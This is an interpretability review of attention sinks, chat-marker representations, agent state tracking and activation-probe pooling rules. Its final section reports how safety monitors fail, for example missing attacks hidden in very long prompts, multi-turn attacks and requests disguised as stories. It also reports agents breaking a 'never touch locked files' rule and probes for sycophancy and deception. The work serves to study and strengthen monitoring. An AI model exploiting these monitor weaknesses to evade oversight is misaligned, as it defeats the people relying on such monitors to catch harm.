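The raw score between two tokens in the first layer is the product of their vectors. At "4", the separator scores 100 and no other token scores above 37, so nearly all the attention goes to the separator. The layer reverses the sign of the separator's −100 and adds the result to "4", which tags it. The same happens at "2". In the second layer, the last token attends only to the two tagged numbers, and equally to each, so the output is their average, 3. The proof shows that this method works, but not that a model has to use it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan nevertheless describe the mechanism as necessary for such tasks.

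The evidence from a real language model comes from Phi-3 Medium, where two sinks in one layer 3 attention head drew the attention of the tokens after them. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. This is consistent with the sinks tagging tokens for later layers to use, but tokens that attend to the same sink also tend to come from the same passage. They could cluster in layer 17 because they share a topic or lie close together, even if no later layer uses the tag.

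The researchers also compressed the model with three methods, only one of which was designed to preserve the weight patterns that produce sinks. Without worked examples, the three compressed models scored about the same on a test of academic knowledge. As the researchers added up to five examples, the model that kept its sinks began to outscore the other two. Tags may help a model keep the examples apart, but compression changes many other things, so this is weak evidence about tags.

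### Do sinks absorb attention or pass something on?

If sinks only absorb unneeded attention, a head should copy almost nothing from them, or at least the same thing every time. Several studies covered in the survey by Su and colleagues found that sinks tend to give heads unusually little to copy, and that in the models tested, what heads did copy was nearly identical across positions and inputs. If later sinks tag tokens, what a head copies from them must differ from one sink to another. Attention weights alone can't distinguish these cases, because a token can receive the same weight in both.

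Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that both accounts are right, with the first token absorbing attention and later sinks tagging tokens. The first token can't pass on anything about the story, but it is less clear whether later sinks can. The survey reports that attention heads also copy very little from the separator tokens in BERT, even though these come after text and can attend to all of it. Some later sinks may therefore only absorb attention.

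Even if later sinks do tag tokens, a shared tag is unlikely to hold world state. In the Phi-3 example, the tag seems to distinguish two groups of tokens, which takes only two values. Recording the apple's location alone takes eight, because the apple can be in any of seven boxes or in none. A tag could help the model tell the description from the operations, or an earlier operation from a later one, but the model would still have to look up where the apple went.

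A sink's vector could in principle hold a fact about the story, such as that a door is open, along with a group label, and pass both on to every later token. The tags would then differ between two stories with sinks in the same places but different outcomes.

### What chat markers hold

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text. A template begins each message with a header that names the writer's role (system, user, assistant or tool) and usually ends it with a closing marker. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that different model families write the same role with entirely different special tokens. Researchers comparing families therefore have to match positions by function.

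The markers between turns are useful for probing because the closing marker is the same token after every message. A probe at that marker can't get its answer from the token itself, so any variation in the activations there must come from the marker's position or the earlier text.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's message with the last template token before the reply, both of which can draw on the whole message. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, the vectors at the end of the message clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. In an accompanying post, they report that models refused harmful requests much less often without the template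 tokens after the message. Two positions a few tokens apart can therefore hold mainly different information, one about the input and the other about the model's next action.

The researchers also tested whether the two directions do different things. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not.

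A marker can also reflect more than the message it closes. Husieva and Alvarez (*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026) found that as context accumulated, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart at the end of the user's turn.

### A choice stored at the end of the user's turn

The most detailed patching evidence comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, let the model choose which to do, and worked out a preference score for each task. They trained a linear probe to predict that score from the activations after the model had read one task. Its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of training.

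In Gemma, preference probes did almost equally well at the end-of-turn marker, at the word naming the assistant's role, and at the final line break before the reply. They did worse on activations averaged over the words of the task. Other directions at the end-of-turn marker also predicted preferences, but only for topics seen in training, so those directions probably encode the topic.

Gilg and colleagues ran each pair of tasks in both orders, then patched the vectors at the end-of-turn marker and the line break after it from one run into the other, at all layers. This flipped Gemma's choice in 56.9% of cases. In a pilot, patching only the line break had no effect. Patching one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. After layer 35, a probe could still read the preference well,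 but the model had already used it.

To find out what the marker holds, they took 200 cases and changed the prompt that received the vectors.

| Change to the receiving prompt, besides the order | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Labels changed from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" | 75% |
| Both tasks replaced with unrelated ones | 31% |

The last row suggests that the marker holds something like "the first task", which works as a pointer even if the tasks are new. Gilg and colleagues think the marker also records which task the model preferred, because flips were more common when the original tasks were present. That inference is less secure. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, copying a record of that task should leave its choice unchanged, so the flips in those pairs must come from the pointer. Flips may be less common with unrelated tasks because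 the copied vector fits the new prompt less well.

These results may not carry over to other model families. Qwen's preferences were easier to read than Gemma's but harder to change. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other could move Gemma's choice from about 1% to 99%. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest effect on Qwen in the same range was 6 percentage points. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may be because Qwen sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. They didn't run the patching experiment on Qwen, so it is unknown whether its choice is held at the same marker.

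The marker in these experiments comes only a few tokens before the reply, so it is almost a query position. Gemma may have represented its choice there because the reply was about to depend on it. The prompts also didn't describe anything that changed over time. The results are good evidence that an end-of-turn marker can hold a decision, but they don't show that it holds an up-to-date representation of a changing situation.

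### Features that appear at special tokens

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version by breaking each vector into a small number of features and seeing which ones are active. Of the features found only in the chat version, 40% were active mainly at template tokens, such as the markers between turns. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens alone reproduced the chat model's predictions about as well as transferring the more chat-specific half of the features. The markers therefore hold much of what makes a model behave like an assistant. But this is behavior learned in training, not a fact about the current situation.

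The tools for finding features often work badly at special tokens. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, studied sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few features. Researchers usually train them on unrelated texts joined together and cut into blocks. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an autoencoder trained this way on chat data had an average squared error about 20 times larger at special tokens than over all tokens. Training on whole conversations reduced the ratio to about five. If a published set of features contains none for world state at a role header, that may only mean the autoencoder represents the header poorly.

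Li and colleagues also strengthened features linked to role headers. Moderate increases improved the model's replies, while large ones made them repetitive. These general changes in quality show that the features affect the output, but not whether they encode anything about the conversation.

### How very large activations distort averages and probes

Massive activations can distort measurements even if they carry no information. Suppose one number in the vector is 1,000 at the opening token and between −1 and 1 everywhere else. Its average is about 10 over a story of 100 tokens and about 20 over a story of 50. A probe trained on the averages could estimate the story's length from this number alone. Longer stories usually contain more operations, so the probe might seem to track changes when it only measures length.

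Averaging can also make unrelated stories look alike. If two averaged vectors both have 10 in the same coordinate, and the rest of each vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to the rest of the other, their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99.

Probe training has a similar problem. Researchers often divide each number in the vectors by its standard deviation across tokens to put the numbers on a similar scale. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 100. Dividing by it leaves almost no variation among the other 99 tokens, so a probe that penalises large weights can hardly use that number.

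Leaving out a fixed opening token avoids these problems and loses no information, since its vector is the same in every story. Later sinks may hold information, so it is safer to train separate probes for them than to leave them out.

### Gated and linear attention

Newer models reduce the need for sinks by letting a head contribute nothing. One method multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, these gates cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use this design, while GPT-OSS has a learned term that absorbs the unneeded attention.

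Attention sinks and massive activations don't always disappear together. Rizwan and colleagues point out that when the heads of that model shared one gate, the activations shrank but the first token still got 30.1% of the attention. In their own experiments, the two also changed independently, and gating didn't remove the sink. They used models with only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

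Some models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax. Kimi K3, for instance, has 69 linear layers and 24 full attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public models of this general kind, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. Massive activations rose just before each full attention layer and often fell again between these layers. Adding gates to the full attention layers of smaller models made the spikes much weaker but didn't remove them. A spike may therefore make a probe work better or worse in one layer of a hybrid model than in the next, even if both layers hold the same facts.

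Linear attention also adds a place where world state could sit outside any token's vector. Each linear layer keeps a table of numbers of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

Here $F_t$ controls how much of the old table $S_{t-1}$ the layer keeps, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ are row vectors computed from the current token. Some versions can also overwrite an entry, as a model needs to do when the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. A later token reads from the table by multiplying it by its own vector, so a probe on the residual stream can detect only what the current token reads out. The table might hold the contents of all seven boxes while the token's residual stream vector holds those of only one.

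## Where does an agent's picture of its environment sit in its transcript?

An AI agent's transcript contains every kind of position covered so far, including names, verbs, punctuation and markers between turns. A developer writes the instructions, the environment supplies observations and command results, and the model writes its reasoning and commands. The table shows these parts for a small file system that Mouseli and Moayedi built to test how agents keep track of change.

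| Part of the transcript | Example | Information about the lock on gamma.log |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Never touch a locked file." | None |
| First observation | "gamma.log: locked" | Its value at the start |
| Command | `ls` | None |
| Result | A list of the files in the directory | None |
| Event notice | A background job toggled the lock on gamma.log | That the value changed, but not the new value |
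| Reasoning | "It was locked, so it must be unlocked now" | The current value, until the next toggle |

After these events, gamma.log is unlocked, but the environment has only printed its lock value as "locked". The current value appears in the text only if the agent checks the file or works out the value in writing. Even then, it may not stay there, because the standard chat templates of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn.

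### A task with unannounced values

The file system has three log files and a file called report.txt. The agent has up to eight turns, one command per turn, to archive every unlocked log file and leave report.txt locked. It must never touch a locked file. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent can check a lock, but that uses a turn. A short program that replays the history recovers the state of every lock exactly, so the transcript always contains the information the agent needs.

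Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file that was still waiting to be archived. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

The benefit comes mostly from reasoning afresh at each turn rather than from notes that build up over the episode. When Mouseli and Moayedi removed all of Qwen3-8B's earlier reasoning but let it reason at each turn, its violation rate was 1.9%, compared with 1.4% when they kept everything. Earlier reasoning helped more in sixteen-turn episodes, where keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

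### Answers that follow an outdated value

To find out what the models would report about a lock without reasoning, the researchers added a question to the end of the transcript, such as "Is gamma.log currently locked?", and the start of an answer, "gamma.log is currently". They then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

$$s = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

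They evaluated this score using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file scores higher than a randomly chosen unlocked one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every unlocked file scores higher than every locked one.

In the table, a value is outdated if the lock has changed an odd number of times since the environment last printed it or the agent last set it.

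| Model | Last written value | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC after the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Still current | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outdated | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Still current | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Outdated | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A model that always repeated the last written value would score 0 on outdated values. Qwen3-8B's 0.28 is between that and guessing, so its answers favour the old value but don't simply copy it. Another test confirms that the answers depend on the written words. When the researchers changed every visible statement about beta.log's lock to its opposite, the AUROC against the true state fell from 0.93 to 0.17.

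Averaging over all files would hide most of this problem. Qwen3-8B's answers without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.87 across all four files in the same transcripts, because most locks hadn't changed since their value last appeared in the transcript.

### Probes do little better than word counts

Qwen3-8B's activations might contain a state that its answers don't reveal, so Mouseli and Moayedi trained linear probes on the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. They trained a separate probe for each file and layer, and compared the probes with methods that use only the text. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files.

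| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.79 |
| Classifier that sees only weighted word counts | 0.77 |
| Rule that repeats the last written value | 0.76 |
| Program that replays the history | 1.00 |

The gap between the probe and the word counts is small enough to be chance. The probes were also much more accurate just after the text stated a lock's value (0.92 to 0.96) than five turns later (0.55 to 0.70).

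The probes' errors came mainly from outdated values. Their AUROC was 0.83 to 0.97 on current values, depending on the file and layer, but 0.47 to 0.69 on outdated ones.

A stricter test used pairs of transcripts that differ only in the opening value of one lock, which a background job then toggles once, so the file that starts unlocked ends up locked. The word-count classifier ranked all 122 pairs the wrong way round because it doesn't account for the toggle reversing the value. At layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked only 11% of the pairs correctly, so its output also mostly reflected the old value. It did best at layer 20, with 51%, no better than guessing. On pairs without a toggle, the probes were right 80% to 91% of the time.

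These results don't prove that the current value is absent. The probes read only one position, and in most of their training examples the written value was probably still current. A probe that learned to read the written value would have done well on those examples, so training did little to make it learn anything else. Training probes only on toggled locks would be a fairer test.

### The question and the command draw on different tokens

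For their patching experiments, Mouseli and Moayedi again took pairs of transcripts that differ in the opening value of one lock, this time without a toggle. They ended each transcript in two ways, with the question about the lock and with "CMD:", after which the model writes a command. They then copied vectors from the locked version into the unlocked version, one group of tokens and one layer at a time, and measured the recovered fraction $R$ (1 is the full effect). The output is the score $s$ for the question and the log-probability of moving the file for the command.

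In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, copying the question tokens recovered up to 0.72 of the effect on the answer, while copying the history, except for the lock value, recovered at most 0.19. Copying the history recovered up to 0.57 of the effect on the command. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern, with corresponding values of 0.75, 0.06 and 0.39.

The causal mask makes the history's vectors the same with either ending, so the difference must come from what the model reads from them. When a question names a file, the model can look up that file's lock at the question tokens, much as it assembles the contents of a box when asked. "CMD:" names no file, so the model has to choose among several files and commands. This may be why it relies more on information that has already spread through the history when it produces the command.

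The split also appears after a toggle. The table gives $R$ for pairs in which both the answer and the command follow the outdated opening value. $R$ is taken at the layer where the main group of tokens has its largest effect.

| Tokens copied | Qwen3-8B, answer | Qwen3-8B, command | Qwen3.5-9B, answer | Qwen3.5-9B, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, apart from the opening lock value | −0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | 0.86 |
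| Notice of the toggle | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Question, or "CMD:" | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The researchers had to use pairs in which the model gets the lock wrong, because there were almost no others. Both outputs clearly followed the current value in none of Qwen3-8B's 122 pairs and in three of Qwen3.5-9B's 303. The table therefore shows where an outdated value affects the output. It can't show where these models keep the lock's current value, because they hardly ever act on it without reasoning.

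A finer split of the history, again without toggles, gives some evidence that the vector at a later mention of a file's name can hold something about its lock that the model uses. Some transcripts mention the file again without giving its lock, for example in a list of files. Copying the tokens of these later mentions affected the command more than copying the same number of mentions of other files, by 0.15 in Qwen3-8B and 0.11 in Qwen3.5-9B. However, only 29 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 49 for Qwen3.5-9B had such a mention, and the lock never changed in them. Copying the tokens of the chat template had little effect.

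The direction within a vector matters as much as the position. At the last token of the question, a probe could read the lock almost perfectly from layer 22 of Qwen3-8B onward (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99), but copying only the part of the vector along the probe's direction recovered at most 0.02 of the effect. A direction computed from the average difference between paired transcripts recovered almost all of it, but had almost no effect on the command (at most 0.02). So a researcher could find a direction that both reads the lock and controls what the model reports about it, and still learn very little about what the agent will do.

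### A correct state doesn't guarantee a safe command

If outdated lock information caused most violations, giving the model correct information should prevent them. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved transcripts for each model and inserted different texts just before the command, including an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The results table gives the share of attempts aimed at a locked file.

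| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct state table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the correct table in the prompt, both models answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but they still tried to move files that the table listed as locked. The violation rate fell partly because the models tried to move files more often. The number of violations didn't fall for Qwen3-8B and hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B checked a lock in 155 of the 400 cases without the table and in only 18 with it, while its moves rose from 79 to 148.

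The ordinary episodes support the same conclusion. When acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on a log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the file's last written value was "locked" and still correct. The model answers questions about such files almost perfectly. Most of its violations therefore come from failing to apply what it can report, and a monitor that read the lock correctly would not have predicted them.

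Correct information helped more in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household chores, and collected 100 cases where the agent ignored something it had just observed. In one, the agent kept searching for a knife after an observation had listed one on the countertop. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact at three points in the transcript, and from each score they subtracted the score for the same question without any history.

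Before the agent wrote the action that led to the observation, the answer favored neither right nor wrong. After the action was written but before the observation arrived, the answer was strongly wrong. It improved slightly after the observation but stayed wrong. The agent's command had apparently created an expectation that the observation didn't correct. When Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the end of the transcript, the answers became correct and the agents completed more tasks.

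The two results are compatible. Once an agent learns where the knife is, its next step is obvious, but an agent that knows which files are locked still has to apply a rule about them. The household agents also reasoned in writing after reading the description, whereas Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B had to issue a command immediately after the table. Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so their experiment doesn't show how much the same description would help in ordinary episodes.

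### The latest reasoning can override the history

When a model reasons before it acts, the reasoning text can affect its action more than the earlier transcript does. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model reason about two versions of a transcript, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked, and then swapped the reasoning. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as when the file was actually unlocked (45). Changing the history but keeping the reasoning the same affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly.

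After a toggle, the swap still worked for Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file 39 times out of 122, up from 4 without the swap. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, whose own reasoning rarely led it to move a toggled file even when the file was unlocked.

The model's command seems to depend on the plan in its reasoning rather than on the stated locks. When the researchers reversed only the statements about a file's lock and left the rest of the reasoning alone, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with the conclusion that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent didn't. Someone reading only the factual statements in that text would have expected a different command.

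Older notes can mislead an agent that no longer reasons. In 75 cases, a note from an earlier turn correctly said that a file was unlocked, and a toggle then locked it. Acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete the newly locked file 10 times when the prompt contained only past commands and observations, and 31 times when it also contained the notes. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it still made this error 21 times. In all 21 cases, the file had also been toggled earlier in the episode, and the model seems to have confused the two toggles. In a repeat of the experiment, labeling each notice with its place in the sequence reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

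### What other agent probes have read

Other researchers have probed agents in richer environments, but they often decode the chance of success rather than a fact about the environment. The clearest exception is *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), in which Emami, Qiang and Graf fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to plan in two puzzle worlds, one about stacking blocks and one about delivering packages. The main training texts gave the starting state, the goal and a list of actions, but never the states in between.

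*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) decoded facts about real code as agents edited it. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) decoded whether each step was likely to lead to success in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments in text. Each step's label was the agent's average reward over many continuations from that point. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the final outcomes of coding runs that Silva and colleagues had published.

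| Study | Model | Tokens the probe reads | What it decodes | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emami and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | Average over the tokens of one action, brackets included | Whether the action is allowed | Almost perfectly |
| Emami and colleagues | The same | The same | Facts that hold after the action | From perfectly to poorly, depending on the fact |
| Silva and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 | Every fifth token the agent wrote | Whether the current code passes its tests | AUROC up to 0.83 and 0.73 |
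| Kaur and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Last token of the transcript at each step | Likely success | 60–95% accuracy in ALFWorld, 83–100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 | Last token the agent wrote after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 | Final success | Weakly, when comparing runs of the same task |

In the planners, the probes could always detect whether the robot arm was empty, but the action's name already determines this. Putting down or stacking a block empties the arm, and picking up or unstacking a block fills it. The probes did poorly on whether one particular block was on another, which often depends on earlier actions. They scored almost perfectly on whether an action was allowed, which also depends on earlier actions. That score is the best evidence here that the vectors at an action's tokens hold some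 information about the current state.

The planners' outputs often didn't reflect that knowledge. In models trained on the shortest solutions, probes could still separate allowed from forbidden actions, but the models gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one in only 9% of block-stacking plans and 4% of delivery plans. Models trained on random sequences of allowed actions did so in about 80% of plans. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations changes the plan.

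For the coding agents, the probes may partly be detecting how far a run has progressed. Silva and colleagues labelled every token with the state of the code after the latest edit. Unedited code can't have fewer failing tests than at the start, or fail a test that it used to pass, so a probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would score above chance at predicting either. The researchers' control, which retrained the probes on shuffled labels and gave scores of 0.5, doesn't rule this out. They also report that the probes could predict the state of the code up to about 25 steps ahead, but they didn't test whether the agents use any of this information.

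Task difficulty is another possible shortcut. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate it with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only the task's identity has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task. In the Laguna-XS.2 runs, only about 0.07% of the comparisons used to compute an overall AUROC are between runs of the same task. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task, early predictions were weak for every method they tried, including probes on activations. Silva and colleagues' probes could benefit from the same shortcut, but this result doesn't refute their findings, because they decoded the current code rather than the final outcome.

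It may also explain a pattern in the household and science tasks. The probes of Kaur and colleagues were most accurate at the second step (95% in ALFWorld and 100% in ScienceWorld), when the agent had seen almost nothing of its environment. Accuracy in ALFWorld fell to about 75% by the tenth step. If the probes were reading a picture of the environment, their accuracy should have risen as the agent explored. Every ALFWorld accuracy is also a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases per step. Shifting the activations towards success at one step improved the ScienceWorld agent's results by only 1.1%.

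### When the history doesn't stay in the prompt

The file-lock experiments give the most detailed evidence about which positions in an agent's transcript hold its picture of the environment, but they cover only four files and two models from one developer, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B also uses linear attention in some layers, so part of its state could sit outside the residual stream. The patching experiments cover only commands that the models issued without reasoning, whereas most agents reason before issuing commands.

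The full history also stayed in the prompt, so the models could always use the original observations. An agent on a long task may lose access to them when its software shortens or summarises old turns. In the method that Wang and colleagues propose, the agent writes what it expected at each step, compares that with the observation, and updates a short description of its environment. This description replaces most of the earlier transcript. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with this method completed 79.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.8% for the same model trained without it. Earlier observations can then affect the next command only through the description, so a fact that the description omits or gets wrong is lost unless a new observation supplies it.

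## Which positions should a probe or monitor read?

A model produces a vector at every token, but a monitor usually has to give one score for the whole text. The monitor can read a single position, such as the last token before a command, or read every position and combine the results with a pooling rule. In long texts, a monitor can work with one pooling rule and fail with another. A rule that works well for detecting an attack can also fail when the monitor has to track a fact that changes over the course of the text.

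### Seven pooling rules

A linear probe gives the token at position $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector at that position and the text has $n$ tokens. The table lists seven ways to get one score for the whole text. The last two columns show each rule's result on a text in which five adjacent tokens, somewhere in the middle, score 6 and the rest score 0.

| Rule | Formula | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
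|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window $T = 10$ | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax, temperature $\phi = 1$ | $\sum_j e^{s_j/\phi} s_j \,/\, \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Attention | $\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j} (v \cdot x_j) \,/\, \sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}$ | Depends on $q$ | Depends on $q$ |
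| MultiMax, one head | $\sum_h \max_j v_h \cdot x_j$ | 6 | 6 |

The attention rule learns one direction, $q$, that sets how much weight each token gets, and another, $v$, that sets what the token contributes. MultiMax can use several directions, called heads. It finds the highest token score along each head and adds these scores together.

The softmax rule is a weighted average in which a token with a score of 6 counts $e^6 \approx 403$ times as much as a token with a score of 0. That is enough in the short text but not in the long one:

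$$\frac{5e^6}{5e^6 + 995} \times 6 \approx 4.0, \qquad \frac{5e^6}{5e^6 + 99{,}995} \times 6 \approx 0.12$$

Attention has the same weakness. If the irrelevant part of a text becomes 100 times longer, the five tokens keep their share of the weight only if their attention scores are higher by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A probe can do well on short training texts without learning such a large gap.

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If each ordinary token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, the maximum would raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000.

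Whichever rule the designer chooses, it should skip the fixed opening token, whose huge activations can distort an average.

### Conversations of up to 4,000 tokens

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares every rule in the table except MultiMax. Its probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and predict whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training texts. The researchers removed texts that a word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor", then tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical dialogues and conversations with tool use.

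Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, and the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules only on one set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. They used a softmax temperature of 5, so a token with a score of 6 counted only 3.3 times as much as one with a score of 0. This made softmax close to a plain mean, which may be why the two performed similarly.

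The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but this overstates how useful they would be alone. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were, then among a million conversations the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and also flag about 10,000 others, so about one flag in 24 would be correct.

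McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases. The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The probe's figure assumes that the monitored model has already computed the activations.

Some errors look like dilution on a small scale. The probe's score fell when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Single words caused other errors. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed "emergency".

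### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Dilution is much worse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, and set the alarm thresholds without long prompts. They then hid attack requests before, after or within the code of several software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

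| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

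These results fit the arithmetic above. The two rules that average over the whole prompt miss most of the attacks. The rules that take a maximum over single tokens find nearly all of them but raise more false alarms.

Rolling attention is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. In the five-token example, it would give just under 6 at either length if the attention scores equalled the token scores, because only five irrelevant tokens share the window with the five relevant ones. A single stray token can still raise an alarm, but only if the attention weights favour it over its neighbours.

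Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for million-token prompts didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' chips, so they had to keep moving data in and out.

No rule was best at everything. Rolling attention, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The moving-average probe missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

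Here too, a probe combined with a language model had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlap. The probe decided the clear cases and passed 8% of prompts to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The best rule depends on where the evidence is

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For high-stakes conversations, the three probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on new data, and the two last-token probes had 0.69. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best at 0.88 and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

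The reversal happened because the sycophantic and honest replies in the test data followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word. Averaging therefore mixed the one informative token with many uninformative ones. An attention probe stayed competitive because it could learn to give that word more weight. How the probe is trained also matters. For deception, the last-token AUROC was 0.57 with logistic regression and 0.70 with a direction computed from the difference between the two groups' averages.

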